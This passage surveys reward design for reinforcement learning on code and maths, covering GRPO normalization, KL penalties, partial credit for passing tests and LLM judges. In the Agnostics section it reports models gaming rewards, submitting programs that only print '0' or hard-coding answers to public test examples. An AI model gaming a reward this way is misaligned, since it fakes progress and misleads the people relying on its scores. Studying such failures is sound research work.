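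Leaving out the division also shrinks the advantages of correct answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the advantage of a lone correct answer shrinks nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. A developer can compensate with a higher learning rate, which doesn't change the 25 to 1 ratio between the right answer and the wrong one.

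### Scores on different scales

Without the division, however, prompts with more widely spread scores have more influence on training. Suppose a judge's scores for answers to an algebra problem range from 0.1 to 0.9, and those for answers to a geometry problem from 0.50 to 0.58. Even if the judge distinguishes right from wrong answers equally well on both, the algebra problem will produce advantages about ten times as large, so the policy will learn mostly from it.

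Dividing by the standard deviation fixes this only if the reward has not already mixed scores on different scales. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, studied this mixing in models trained on 12 programming contest tasks that have no known best solution, such as finding a short route through many cities. An evaluator runs each program on ten hidden test instances and scores its output on each one. The obvious reward, the average of the ten scores, mixes scales because scores may span thousands of points on one instance and only tens on another.

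Suppose program A beats program B by 10 points on nine instances and loses by 1,000 on the tenth. B is 91 points ahead on average, so GRPO will favour it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't fix this, because it rescales the average and not the individual scores. Lin and colleagues call this problem scale dominance. A plain pass rate avoids it because every test counts as 0 or 1, but a developer who adds up scores from several judges could have this problem.

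They tried removing the scale in two ways, either by normalizing the scores within each instance before averaging them or by replacing the scores with ranks. Their full method, RiVER, also uses ranks but gives the best program on each instance a reward of 1. Other valid programs get between −0.5 and 0.5, and invalid ones get −1. The table gives the models' ratings on similar contests and their average accuracy on three pass/fail benchmarks (two versions of LiveCodeBench, and problems from the USA Computing Olympiad).

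| Reward | Qwen3-8B: contest rating | Qwen3-8B: pass/fail accuracy | GLM-Z1-9B: contest rating | GLM-Z1-9B: pass/fail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 845 | 48.6% | 805 | 42.8% |
| Average of raw scores | 903 | 48.7% | 886 | 44.7% |
| Scores normalized per instance | 935 | 48.2% | 929 | 44.7% |
| Ranks per instance | 960 | 48.5% | 931 | 43.9% |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.0% | 962 | 46.2% |

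Removing the scale raised the contest ratings by 32 to 57 points over training on raw scores, which supports the idea that scale dominance was limiting the models. It did not improve accuracy on the pass/fail benchmarks, where only the full method stood out. Lin and colleagues conclude that what a model learns from raw scores does not transfer to such benchmarks. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this conclusion, but GLM-Z1-9B gained 1.9 points from raw scores, more than half of the 3.5 points it gained from RiVER.

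### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

Scale also matters when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as it often does. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, with $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting policy and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, it is

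$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore

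$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

An error in the score thus has an exponential effect on an answer's odds. If a judge scores a wrong answer 0.2 too high and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of that answer against any accurately scored answer are $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they should be. Even odds become 88 to 12. Adding the same amount to all scores changes nothing, because $Z$ cancels it, but halving all scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

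The factor grows rapidly as the penalty weakens. At $\beta = 0.01$, an error of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 485 million. Lin and colleagues set their penalty to 0.001, and Li and colleagues used none. Training runs stop long before they reach such an optimum, so in practice the limited length of the run is the policy's main protection against a small scoring error. GRPO also weakens the penalty's protection on prompts where the scores are close together, because it scales up the rewards but not the penalty.

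### Likely answers of middling quality

Because runs stop early, it matters which answers gain probability first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked this out for a simple model of training. The policy chooses among a fixed set of answers to one prompt. Each answer has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and in the simplest case training can change each logit separately. The logit of answer $y$ then changes at the rate

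$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current expected reward. An answer gains from a high score, but also from being likely already.

In their example, the best answer has a reward of 1, a middling one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. The policy starts with a probability of 0.5 on the middling answer and, in the hardest version, only 0.05 on the best. They compare training on these rewards with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the middling answer −1. The rates of change at the start follow from the formula:

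| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Change in logit | Proxy reward | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Bad (each of three) | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the middling answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer's probability falls at first, because probabilities must add up to 1. By the time the policy puts 99% on the middling answer and 1% on the best, its expected reward is 0.802 and the logits change at a rate of about 0.002, roughly 200 times more slowly than the middling answer's did at the start. Under the proxy, only the best answer's logit rises, so its probability rises from the start. Simulations by Shang and colleagues show the same pattern, with a longer delay when the best answer starts out less likely.

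Lin and colleagues describe a version of this effect in sampled groups, which they call frequency dominance. If one of 16 programs scores 1, ten score 0.8 and five score 0, the best program is 0.44 above the mean and each of the ten middling programs is 0.24 above it. Together, those ten receive 5.4 times as much weight as the best program. If they are all variants of the same program, training will mostly reinforce that program. RiVER tries to counter this by giving the best program a larger reward.

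Shang and colleagues classify scoring errors by their effect on the true reward. The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm if the policy is more likely to produce it than the best answer at the start of training. The policy may then get stuck on the bad answer for a while, even though the best answer still has the highest score.

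A scoring error is benign if it has little effect on training. For example, an incorrect score can be benign if it is below the policy's expected reward at the start of training, because an answer with such a score generally doesn't gain probability. If the policy averages 0.5, it hardly matters whether a wrong answer gets 0 or 0.2. The exception is the best answer, which needs its high score. On hard problems the average is low, so a wrong answer is more likely to score above it. If all the answers in a group are wrong but their scores differ, at least one scores above the group's average.

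Errors on very unlikely answers are also benign, but the proof only covers answers whose probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The result therefore doesn't rule out a policy finding a rare exploit late in a long run.

Finally, an error is beneficial if it speeds up learning, as the low score for the middling answer does in the example. The main theorem concerns this case. For any length of time $T$, if the best answer's initial probability is low enough, training on the true reward takes at least $T$ longer than training on the proxy to come close to the maximum.

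The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It covers a single prompt and a linear softmax policy, in which the logits are linear functions of the parameters. It also assumes infinitely small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples. The detailed version also requires the middling answer to dominate from the start. With the rewards in the example, the bad answers can start with a total probability of at most 8% and the best answer with less than about one in a million, which leaves about 92% or more for the middling answer. The simulations start with 50% on the middling answer and at least 5% on the best, which suggests that the effect also occurs outside the conditions of the proof.

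"Arbitrarily long" also makes the difference between the two rewards sound larger than it is. If $p$ is the best answer's initial probability, learning time grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ under the true reward and at most as fast as $p^{-1}$ under the proxy. Learning is slow under both rewards when $p$ is tiny. The ratio between the two bounds doubles only when $p$ falls by a factor of 8,192, though the actual ratio may be larger.

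The effect of rewarding a middling answer also depends on how that answer is related to the best one. In a further analysis, Shang and colleagues drop the assumption that training can change each logit separately. If making the middling answer more likely also makes the best one more likely, rewarding it need not delay learning the best answer, and may even be necessary if the two are extremely similar. If it makes the best answer less likely, the delay grows and the policy may never learn the best answer. A program with an off-by-one error shares nearly all of its text with the correct program, so rewarding it probably makes the correct program more likely too. Rewarding a program that tries every possibility, when the task needs a fast algorithm, is more likely to have the opposite effect.

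GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the theorem leaves out, should shorten such delays. If one answer in a group scores 1 and the other seven score 0.8, the division gives the higher-scored answer an advantage of +2.65. The same amplification does damage among wrong answers. It also can't help until a group contains the better answer, and most groups won't if that answer is rare. Shang and colleagues found that small language models trained with GRPO can still stall in this way when given partial credit for meeting one of two constraints.

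They also tested whether their categories help predict which reward model will produce the best policy. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on chat prompts, each with 13 different reward models, and used another reward model in place of the true reward. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking as an error. Their version of the measure ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The categories explain some of what makes a reward useful for training, but evidently not most of it.

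### Slow learning from an accurate reward

A reward can also slow learning without making any ranking errors. Razin and colleagues examine the reward's variance over the answers the policy is likely to give. For a pass/fail check with pass rate $p$, this variance is $p(1-p)$. The squeezed judge from the earlier example, which scores answers 0.95 or 0.90, ranks them just as well, but its variance is 400 times smaller because the gap between its scores is 0.05 instead of 1.

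One theorem shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If a judge's scores differ by only a twentieth as much as the check's, this lower bound is about seven times as high for the judge as for the check. The actual slowdown without a KL penalty is 20-fold, because every gradient is a twentieth as large. A second theorem shows that learning from a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can produce fast learning if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. Both theorems concern training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

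In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO on chat prompts. They used a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five less accurate reward models on the strong model's preferences, and built a sixth by compressing its scores without changing their order. The sixth had an accuracy of 100% but a variance of only 0.11. The other five ranked 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63.

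The policy trained on the compressed scores improved much more slowly than those trained on the less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the compressed scores are included, and six reward models are too few for precise correlations.

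In the first two passes, training on some of the inaccurate reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, because the true reward had a variance of only 0.26. The advantage did not last, because with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as reward hacking set in.

The initial reward variance can also be a misleading guide to learning speed. In Shang and colleagues' example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the proxy, yet the policy learns faster with the proxy. The variance under the true reward later falls to about 0.0004, when the policy puts 99% of its probability on the answer worth 0.8 and the rest on the answer worth 1.

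The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on which answers the policy tends to give. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, produced the largest rise in its own score for every language model, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with that score.

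## Does partial credit for passing some tests help?

The pass rate provides a training signal when every program in a group fails, but it may also favour programs that are no closer to a correct one. Li and colleagues tested which effect matters more by training the same models with each reward.

### The same training with two rewards

They used two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one that does not, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model with GRPO on the same 3,521 programming problems, once with the pass/fail reward and once with the pass rate. They repeated the comparison with RLOO for the DeepSeek model. All other settings stayed the same, including the learning rate, the 768 updates and the 16 answers per problem. Each trained model then wrote 16 programs for each of 403 newer problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench.

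If $c$ of the $n$ programs for a problem pass all its tests, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs drawn from them passes is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is the share of programs that pass, averaged over problems. With $n = 16$, pass@16 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1: pass/fail | pass@1: pass rate | pass@16: pass/fail | pass@16: pass rate |
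|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In three of the four comparisons, the two rewards give pass@1 scores within 0.3 points of each other. In the fourth, the pass-rate reward gives a score 2.2 points lower. It also gives lower pass@16 scores in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

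That is a difference of only seven to nine problems out of 403. For the DeepSeek model under GRPO, Li and colleagues counted 15 test problems that only the pass/fail version solved and 8 that only the pass-rate version solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 21% of the time. The other three comparisons also favor pass/fail, but they aren't independent because they use the same test problems. The results make a large benefit from pass rates unlikely in this setting, and they are only weak evidence of a small loss.

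Using the pass rate as the reward sped up early training under GRPO, but training with the pass/fail reward caught up. By the end, the two versions of the DeepSeek model had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. If partial credit helped the model learn to solve problems that it could not learn from a pass/fail reward, the two versions should have differed more.

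Li and colleagues also tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model. One gives harder tests more weight, as Xiaomi did for MiMo. They estimated each test's difficulty from how often three models, including the DeepSeek model, passed it, then sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard. The trained model scored 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than with the plain pass rate. Xiaomi has not published all the details of its reward, so this only approximates MiMo's method.

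The other refinement uses partial credit as a warm-up, with the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the pass/fail reward for the remaining 512. This sped up early training, but the final scores of 40.6% and 57.8% were practically the same as with pass/fail rewards throughout. Li and colleagues mention that DELTA, a 2025 project on synthetic tasks, used the same sequence to get models to learn new algorithms. A warm-up can help more there if the policy starts with almost no successes, whereas the DeepSeek model ended up solving about three quarters of its training problems under either reward.

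The experiments used the same training settings for every reward. That is the right choice for isolating the effect of the reward, but it leaves open whether pass-rate rewards would work better with, say, a different learning rate.

### Which way the updates push

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs usually pass all of a problem's tests or none of them, which would make the pass rate almost the same reward as pass/fail. Among groups whose scores were not all equal, 77.5% had three or more different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in them had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

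They then examined whether the updates make correct programs more likely. They took an early checkpoint from the DeepSeek model's pass-rate run and looked for problems on which all 16 programs failed, which is where partial credit should be most useful. For each one, they had the much larger DeepSeek-R1 write solutions until one passed every test. This gave them 392 problems, each with a correct reference program $y_{\text{full}}$ that training never used. For each problem, they made a single small update of the kind that GRPO makes,

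$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

and measured how much it changed the log-probability of the reference program:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. For a small step, a first-order approximation shows what $\Delta$ depends on:

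$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \,\bigl\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}}) \bigr\rangle$$

The inner product is positive if making program $y_i$ more likely also makes the reference more likely. A program that resembles the reference but has a bug probably has a large inner product. If its pass rate is below average, its advantage is negative, and the update makes both the program and the reference less likely.

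Across the 392 problems, $\Delta$ was close to zero. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the reference to the group with a reward of 1, $\Delta$ was noticeably positive under both rewards. On 20 of the problems, they applied the update for one program at a time. In many groups, some programs raised the probability of the reference and others lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled out.

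The comparison slightly favors the added program, because that program is a paraphrase of the one whose probability the probe measures. A pass/fail reward would have produced no update on these groups, so the relevant comparison is between the pass rate's negligible effect and no effect. The probe also follows only one correct program per problem, so it would miss any increase in the probability of other correct programs. Still, its result fits the training results well. Partial credit produced many updates where pass/fail produced none, but those updates had no consistent direction.

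In one example from the paper, the task is to compute, for every cell in a grid of numbers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the cells into a single enormous integer and divided it by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the reference solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on the pass rate made the slow program more likely and the nearly correct one less likely.

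To find out how common such cases are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference and identify why it failed. They counted a program as "harmful" if it used a different core algorithm, relied on guesswork or special cases that suit the tests, or was too slow, and as "helpful" if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

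These numbers are weaker evidence against partial credit than they may seem. In the other 202 of the 318 problems, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one, so the pass rate carries some information about which approach is better. The 57.4% figure requires only one conflicting pair among 16 programs.

A language model also assigned all of the labels, and its prompt included each program's pass rate. When Li and colleagues varied the prompt and tried GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the share of problems in which a harmful program ranked highest stayed between 29% and 37%. Conflicting updates became less common, however. GPT-5.4 found them in only 21.5 to 26.6% of problems, and DeepSeek-R1, the original judge, found them in 21.7% when the prompt required strong evidence before calling a program harmful. Li and colleagues' conclusion that neither finding depends on the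 judge is therefore too strong for conflicting updates. A program that uses a different algorithm may also still lead to a correct solution, since many problems have more than one.

### Credit for a program that runs

Pass rates at least measure whether outputs are right, but some developers give credit to programs that merely run without an error. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to program in languages with little training data, such as Lua and Fortran. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B and Lua, they gave a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output.

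The model learned to collect the 0.2 partial credit. Its reward from partial credit rose faster than its reward from correct programs, and it often announced a "draft" answer and then submitted a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". The two models trained with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out Codeforces problems, compared with 24.8% for the model trained on pass/fail rewards. On a version of LiveCodeBench, they solved 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The LiveCodeBench difference may be partly luck, because two further pass/fail runs in a separate series of experiments scored only 19.9% and 21.6%. The Codeforces difference is much larger, though the test has only 105 problems.

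A short calculation shows why printing "0" is attractive. Suppose an honest attempt is correct with probability $c$, crashes with probability $x$, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong output. Its expected reward is $c + 0.2(1 - c - x)$, and the program that prints "0" gets at least 0.2. The honest attempt earns more only if

$$0.8c > 0.2x, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad c > \frac{x}{4}$$

A model that is right 10% of the time and crashes 60% of the time therefore earns more reward by not trying. This is likely to happen when a model is new to a language, which is also when partial credit looks most useful.

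The reward of 1 for a correct program doesn't protect against this either. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used groups of 32. Suppose one program in a group is correct, 15 run but are wrong and get 0.2 each, and 16 crash and get 0. The mean reward is 0.125, so the 15 wrong programs that run are above average. GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of +4.72 and each of those 15 an advantage of +0.40, for a total of +6.07. If no program is correct and half of them run, those that run get +1 each. They would get the same advantage if the partial credit were 0.02, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the scale.

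Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which appear in the prompt as examples. The models tended to hard-code the answers to those examples. The researchers kept the pass/fail reward.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a much more generous scale. If a program passes $k$ of $T$ tests, its score for function is:

| What the program does | Score |
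|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses as Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Runs and prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of the $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

A program that prints "0" gets at least 0.6 on this scale, three times what it got in the Lua experiment. The score is the same whether the program prints a nearly correct answer or something irrelevant. There is some reason to reward printing, since about 25% of the failed programs in their benchmark of existing models printed nothing, and a program that computes the right value but never prints it needs just one more line.

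Their experiment is too small to show whether the scale works. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network rather than a group average, and tested each version on 20 problems. The version they favour wrote valid Python for 60% of the problems, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one of the 20. Two other versions trained with PPO fell to 15% and 25% valid Python. The single success is weak evidence, because a program that always prints the same thing can also pass a test by luck.

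Their reported average rewards don't match the scale either. The total reward is 0.6 times the score for function plus 0.4 times a security score, which was 1 for every version. If 60% of programs parse, the score for function averages at least 0.12 and the total at least 0.47, but they report 0.41. They may have calculated the averages from the tests alone. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and list a comparison with a pass/fail reward among the experiments still to do.

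Evidence suggests that a model can learn a programming language without credit for valid syntax. Before training, only 0.09% of Qwen3-4B's Fortran programs passed all tests, or 158 programs over the whole training set. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues put advice about Fortran in the prompt and trained the model on pass/fail rewards alone. The reward was zero for the first several updates, but 6.64% of the programs the model wrote during training passed, and its score on their LiveCodeBench problems rose from about 0 to 15%. In a similar run with OCaml, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, according to labels from Claude Sonnet 4, even though the reward gave no separate credit for valid syntax.

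The likely reason is that a training set contains some easy problems. The model writes its first correct programs for these, and what it learns about the language from them carries over to harder problems. Some groups can therefore contain a correct program even when the average success rate is 0.09%. The training worked with groups of 32 and more than 5,000 problems, but it did not improve two smaller models, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

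### One easy requirement and one hard one

Partial credit can also hold a model back when everything it rewards is really part of the task. Shang and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-1.7B answer chat prompts with two formal constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. All prompts in a dataset had the same two constraints. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

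When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the model met the two constraints about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work. The paper's theorem on middling answers predicts this pattern if the middling answers are those that meet only the easier constraint.

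Sampling makes such a stall hard to escape. Suppose the model meets both constraints in 2% of its answers. About 15% of groups of eight then contain such an answer. If training shifts probability towards answers that meet only the easy constraint, and the 2% drops to 0.2%, fewer than 2% of groups contain one. Once the model always meets the easy constraint, every answer in nearly all groups scores 0.5 and all the advantages in those groups are zero, which is the problem partial credit was supposed to solve.

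Shang and colleagues also report cases in which one constraint was far easier than the other, yet the model learned both quickly with partial credit after failing to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. A large gap between the initial probabilities is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict that partial credit will fail. Two formatting rules are also simpler than a test suite, where one bug can make many tests fail and the hard ones may all depend on the same idea.

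### Giving hard tests more weight

Test suites tend to have many easy tests and few hard ones. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write several programs for each problem in TACO, a collection of programming problems, and counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. In two other collections, this was true of 58% and 57% of the problems.

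To see what this does to training, write the reward as a weighted sum over tests. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the program passes test $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_j$ the test's weight, and $\rho_j$ the share of programs in the group that pass it. The group's average reward is $\sum_j w_j \rho_j$, so without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a program is

$$A = \sum_j w_j\,(s_j - \rho_j)$$

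With equal weights, passing a test that 20% of the group passes adds 0.8 to this sum. Passing a test that 95% of the group passes adds only 0.05, but failing it subtracts 0.95, and there may be a hundred such easy tests. A program that makes progress on the hard tests can therefore lose more by failing a few easy ones than it gains. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

Their method, VeRPO, reduces a test's weight if the group passes it often, and reduces it further if many other tests in the suite are about equally difficult:

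$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat{N}(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 2, $\hat{N}(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests whose pass rate is near $\rho_j$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A hundred equally easy tests together carry about as much weight as one such test alone.

They illustrate the effect with a suite of 100 easy tests, which 95% of the group passes, and 10 hard ones, which 20% passes. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

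| Reward | Program A | Program B | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Under the first two rewards, both programs are below average, and B is lower than A. Under VeRPO's weights, only B is above average. Weighting by difficulty alone isn't enough, because the easy tests outnumber the hard ones ten to one and each easy test still has more than a fifth of a hard test's weight.

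B may not deserve its higher score, because it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. It may contain the idea that the hard tests require, or it may print a fixed answer that happens to be right for half of the tests in each group. VeRPO corrects for the number of easy tests, but it gives the same credit for passing a hard test regardless of why the program passes.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems, allowing up to four attempts at each and showing the model the test results after every failed attempt. VeRPO adds its weighted partial credit for each attempt to a pass/fail reward for the whole sequence. They report a pass@1 of 40.4% on Codeforces problems, compared with 31.6% for GRPO with a pass/fail reward. The table gives their results with parts of the method removed or replaced. The last column is the unweighted average of the five benchmarks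 they use for these comparisons.

| Reward, with up to four attempts | Codeforces | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, standard GRPO | 31.6% | 51.5% |
| Pass rate only | 29.4% | 50.7% |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.2% | 51.7% |
| VeRPO's weights only | 37.6% | 53.7% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.7% | 52.5% |
| Pass/fail plus pass rate | 35.8% | 53.1% |
| VeRPO | 40.4% | 55.0% |

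Partial credit accounts for only part of VeRPO's 8.8-point gain over standard GRPO on Codeforces. Without it, VeRPO is still 3.1 points ahead, and that version differs from GRPO in other ways, including a reward that shrinks by 5% with every attempt. Adding the weighted partial credit raises the score by another 5.8 points, while adding the plain pass rate instead raises it by only 1.1.

Squaring the pass rate also favours programs that are nearly finished. Going from five tests out of ten to six then adds 0.11 to the reward, and going from nine to ten adds 0.19. Squaring can also change which programs training reinforces. In a group with pass rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the middle program is above the average of 0.57. After squaring, its score of 0.36 is below the average of 0.40, so training makes it less likely. But squaring never changes the order of two programs, so a slow program that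 passes 84% of the tests still gets a higher reward than a nearly correct one that passes fewer.

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "squared-incentive" reward to train models that revise their own programs. It reports that the trained models, with 4 billion parameters, outperform models with 32 billion. The small models were also trained on data built from their own earlier attempts, and they could test and revise each program repeatedly, while the larger models got one attempt. The result shows that learning to revise is worthwhile, but it is not evidence for the squared reward in particular.

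### Why VeRPO gains and plain pass rates do not

Li and colleagues' results are closer to Wang and colleagues' than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both found that the plain pass rate is no better than pass/fail. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it was worse on three of five benchmarks and slightly better on the other two. Weighting tests by difficulty did not help in Li and colleagues' experiments. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it helped on Codeforces but hardly changed the average. The remaining difference is that only Wang and colleagues tried correcting for the number of similar tests.

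The size of the test suites is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues' training problems have 104 tests on average, and LeetCodeDataset, which supplied three quarters of Li and colleagues' training problems, has 100. The choice of model doesn't explain it either. Rewarding the pass rate worked worst on Qwen3-4B in Li and colleagues' experiments, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments the same model averaged 55.9% after training with VeRPO and 52.3% after standard GRPO.

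The number of attempts is a better candidate explanation. Li and colleagues gave the policy one attempt, so it could not repair a failed program. In VeRPO's main experiments, the policy sees which tests failed and can try again, so a program that needs one small fix is worth more than one that needs rewriting. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested with a single attempt, the average gain over pass/fail shrank from 3.1 points to 1.3. Scoring each attempt separately cannot be the whole explanation, because rewarding the plain pass rate on each attempt did worse than pass/fail.

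A gain of 1.3 points is about as large as the differences Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw between runs with identical settings. Wang and colleagues' gain of 8.8 points on Codeforces is much larger than those differences, but it is their largest and comes from the setting most favourable to partial credit. They also report only pass@1. In Li and colleagues' results, rewarding the pass rate did worse than rewarding pass/fail in all four comparisons on pass@4, pass@8 and pass@16, but not on pass@1. Training with VeRPO might therefore help a model solve more problems on the first try while reducing the variety of solutions it can find.

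## Where do LLM judges misgrade checkable answers?

Unlike tests, which run a program to show what it does, an LLM judge only reads, and its accuracy depends on the task. It may compare a final answer with a reference answer, grade a whole solution without a reference, or predict whether a program works. Comparing with a reference is the easiest of these tasks and the one where judges have the clearest advantage over rule-based grading.

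### Correct answers that rules reject

Rule-based checks of maths answers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in RLVR rewards. In maths, at least 99% of the answers that these checks accept are correct, but they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers. One audit in the review found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation.

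*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a typical case of an exact-match rule rejecting a correct answer. The problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The reference answer is 448/15625, and the model answered 0.028672, which is the same number. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a model gave the right ten integers but split them into two lists and put the smaller ones first. Two of three rule-based checkers rejected the answer, while OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, accepted it.

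Better rules can recover some of these answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that ran four configurations of widely used maths checkers on the same reference answers, rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. A developer who sees many false rejections may need a different configuration rather than an LLM judge.

Judges do much better than rules, though, when answers take many forms. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compared graders on four benchmarks. Each item has a question, a reference answer, a response and a label for whether the response is correct. The table shows how often some of the graders agreed with the label.

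| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6% | 70.8% | 57.4% |
| Math-Verify, a library of rules | 67.0% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a trained judge | 92.6% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, a general model | 96.3% | 90.3% | 91.0% |

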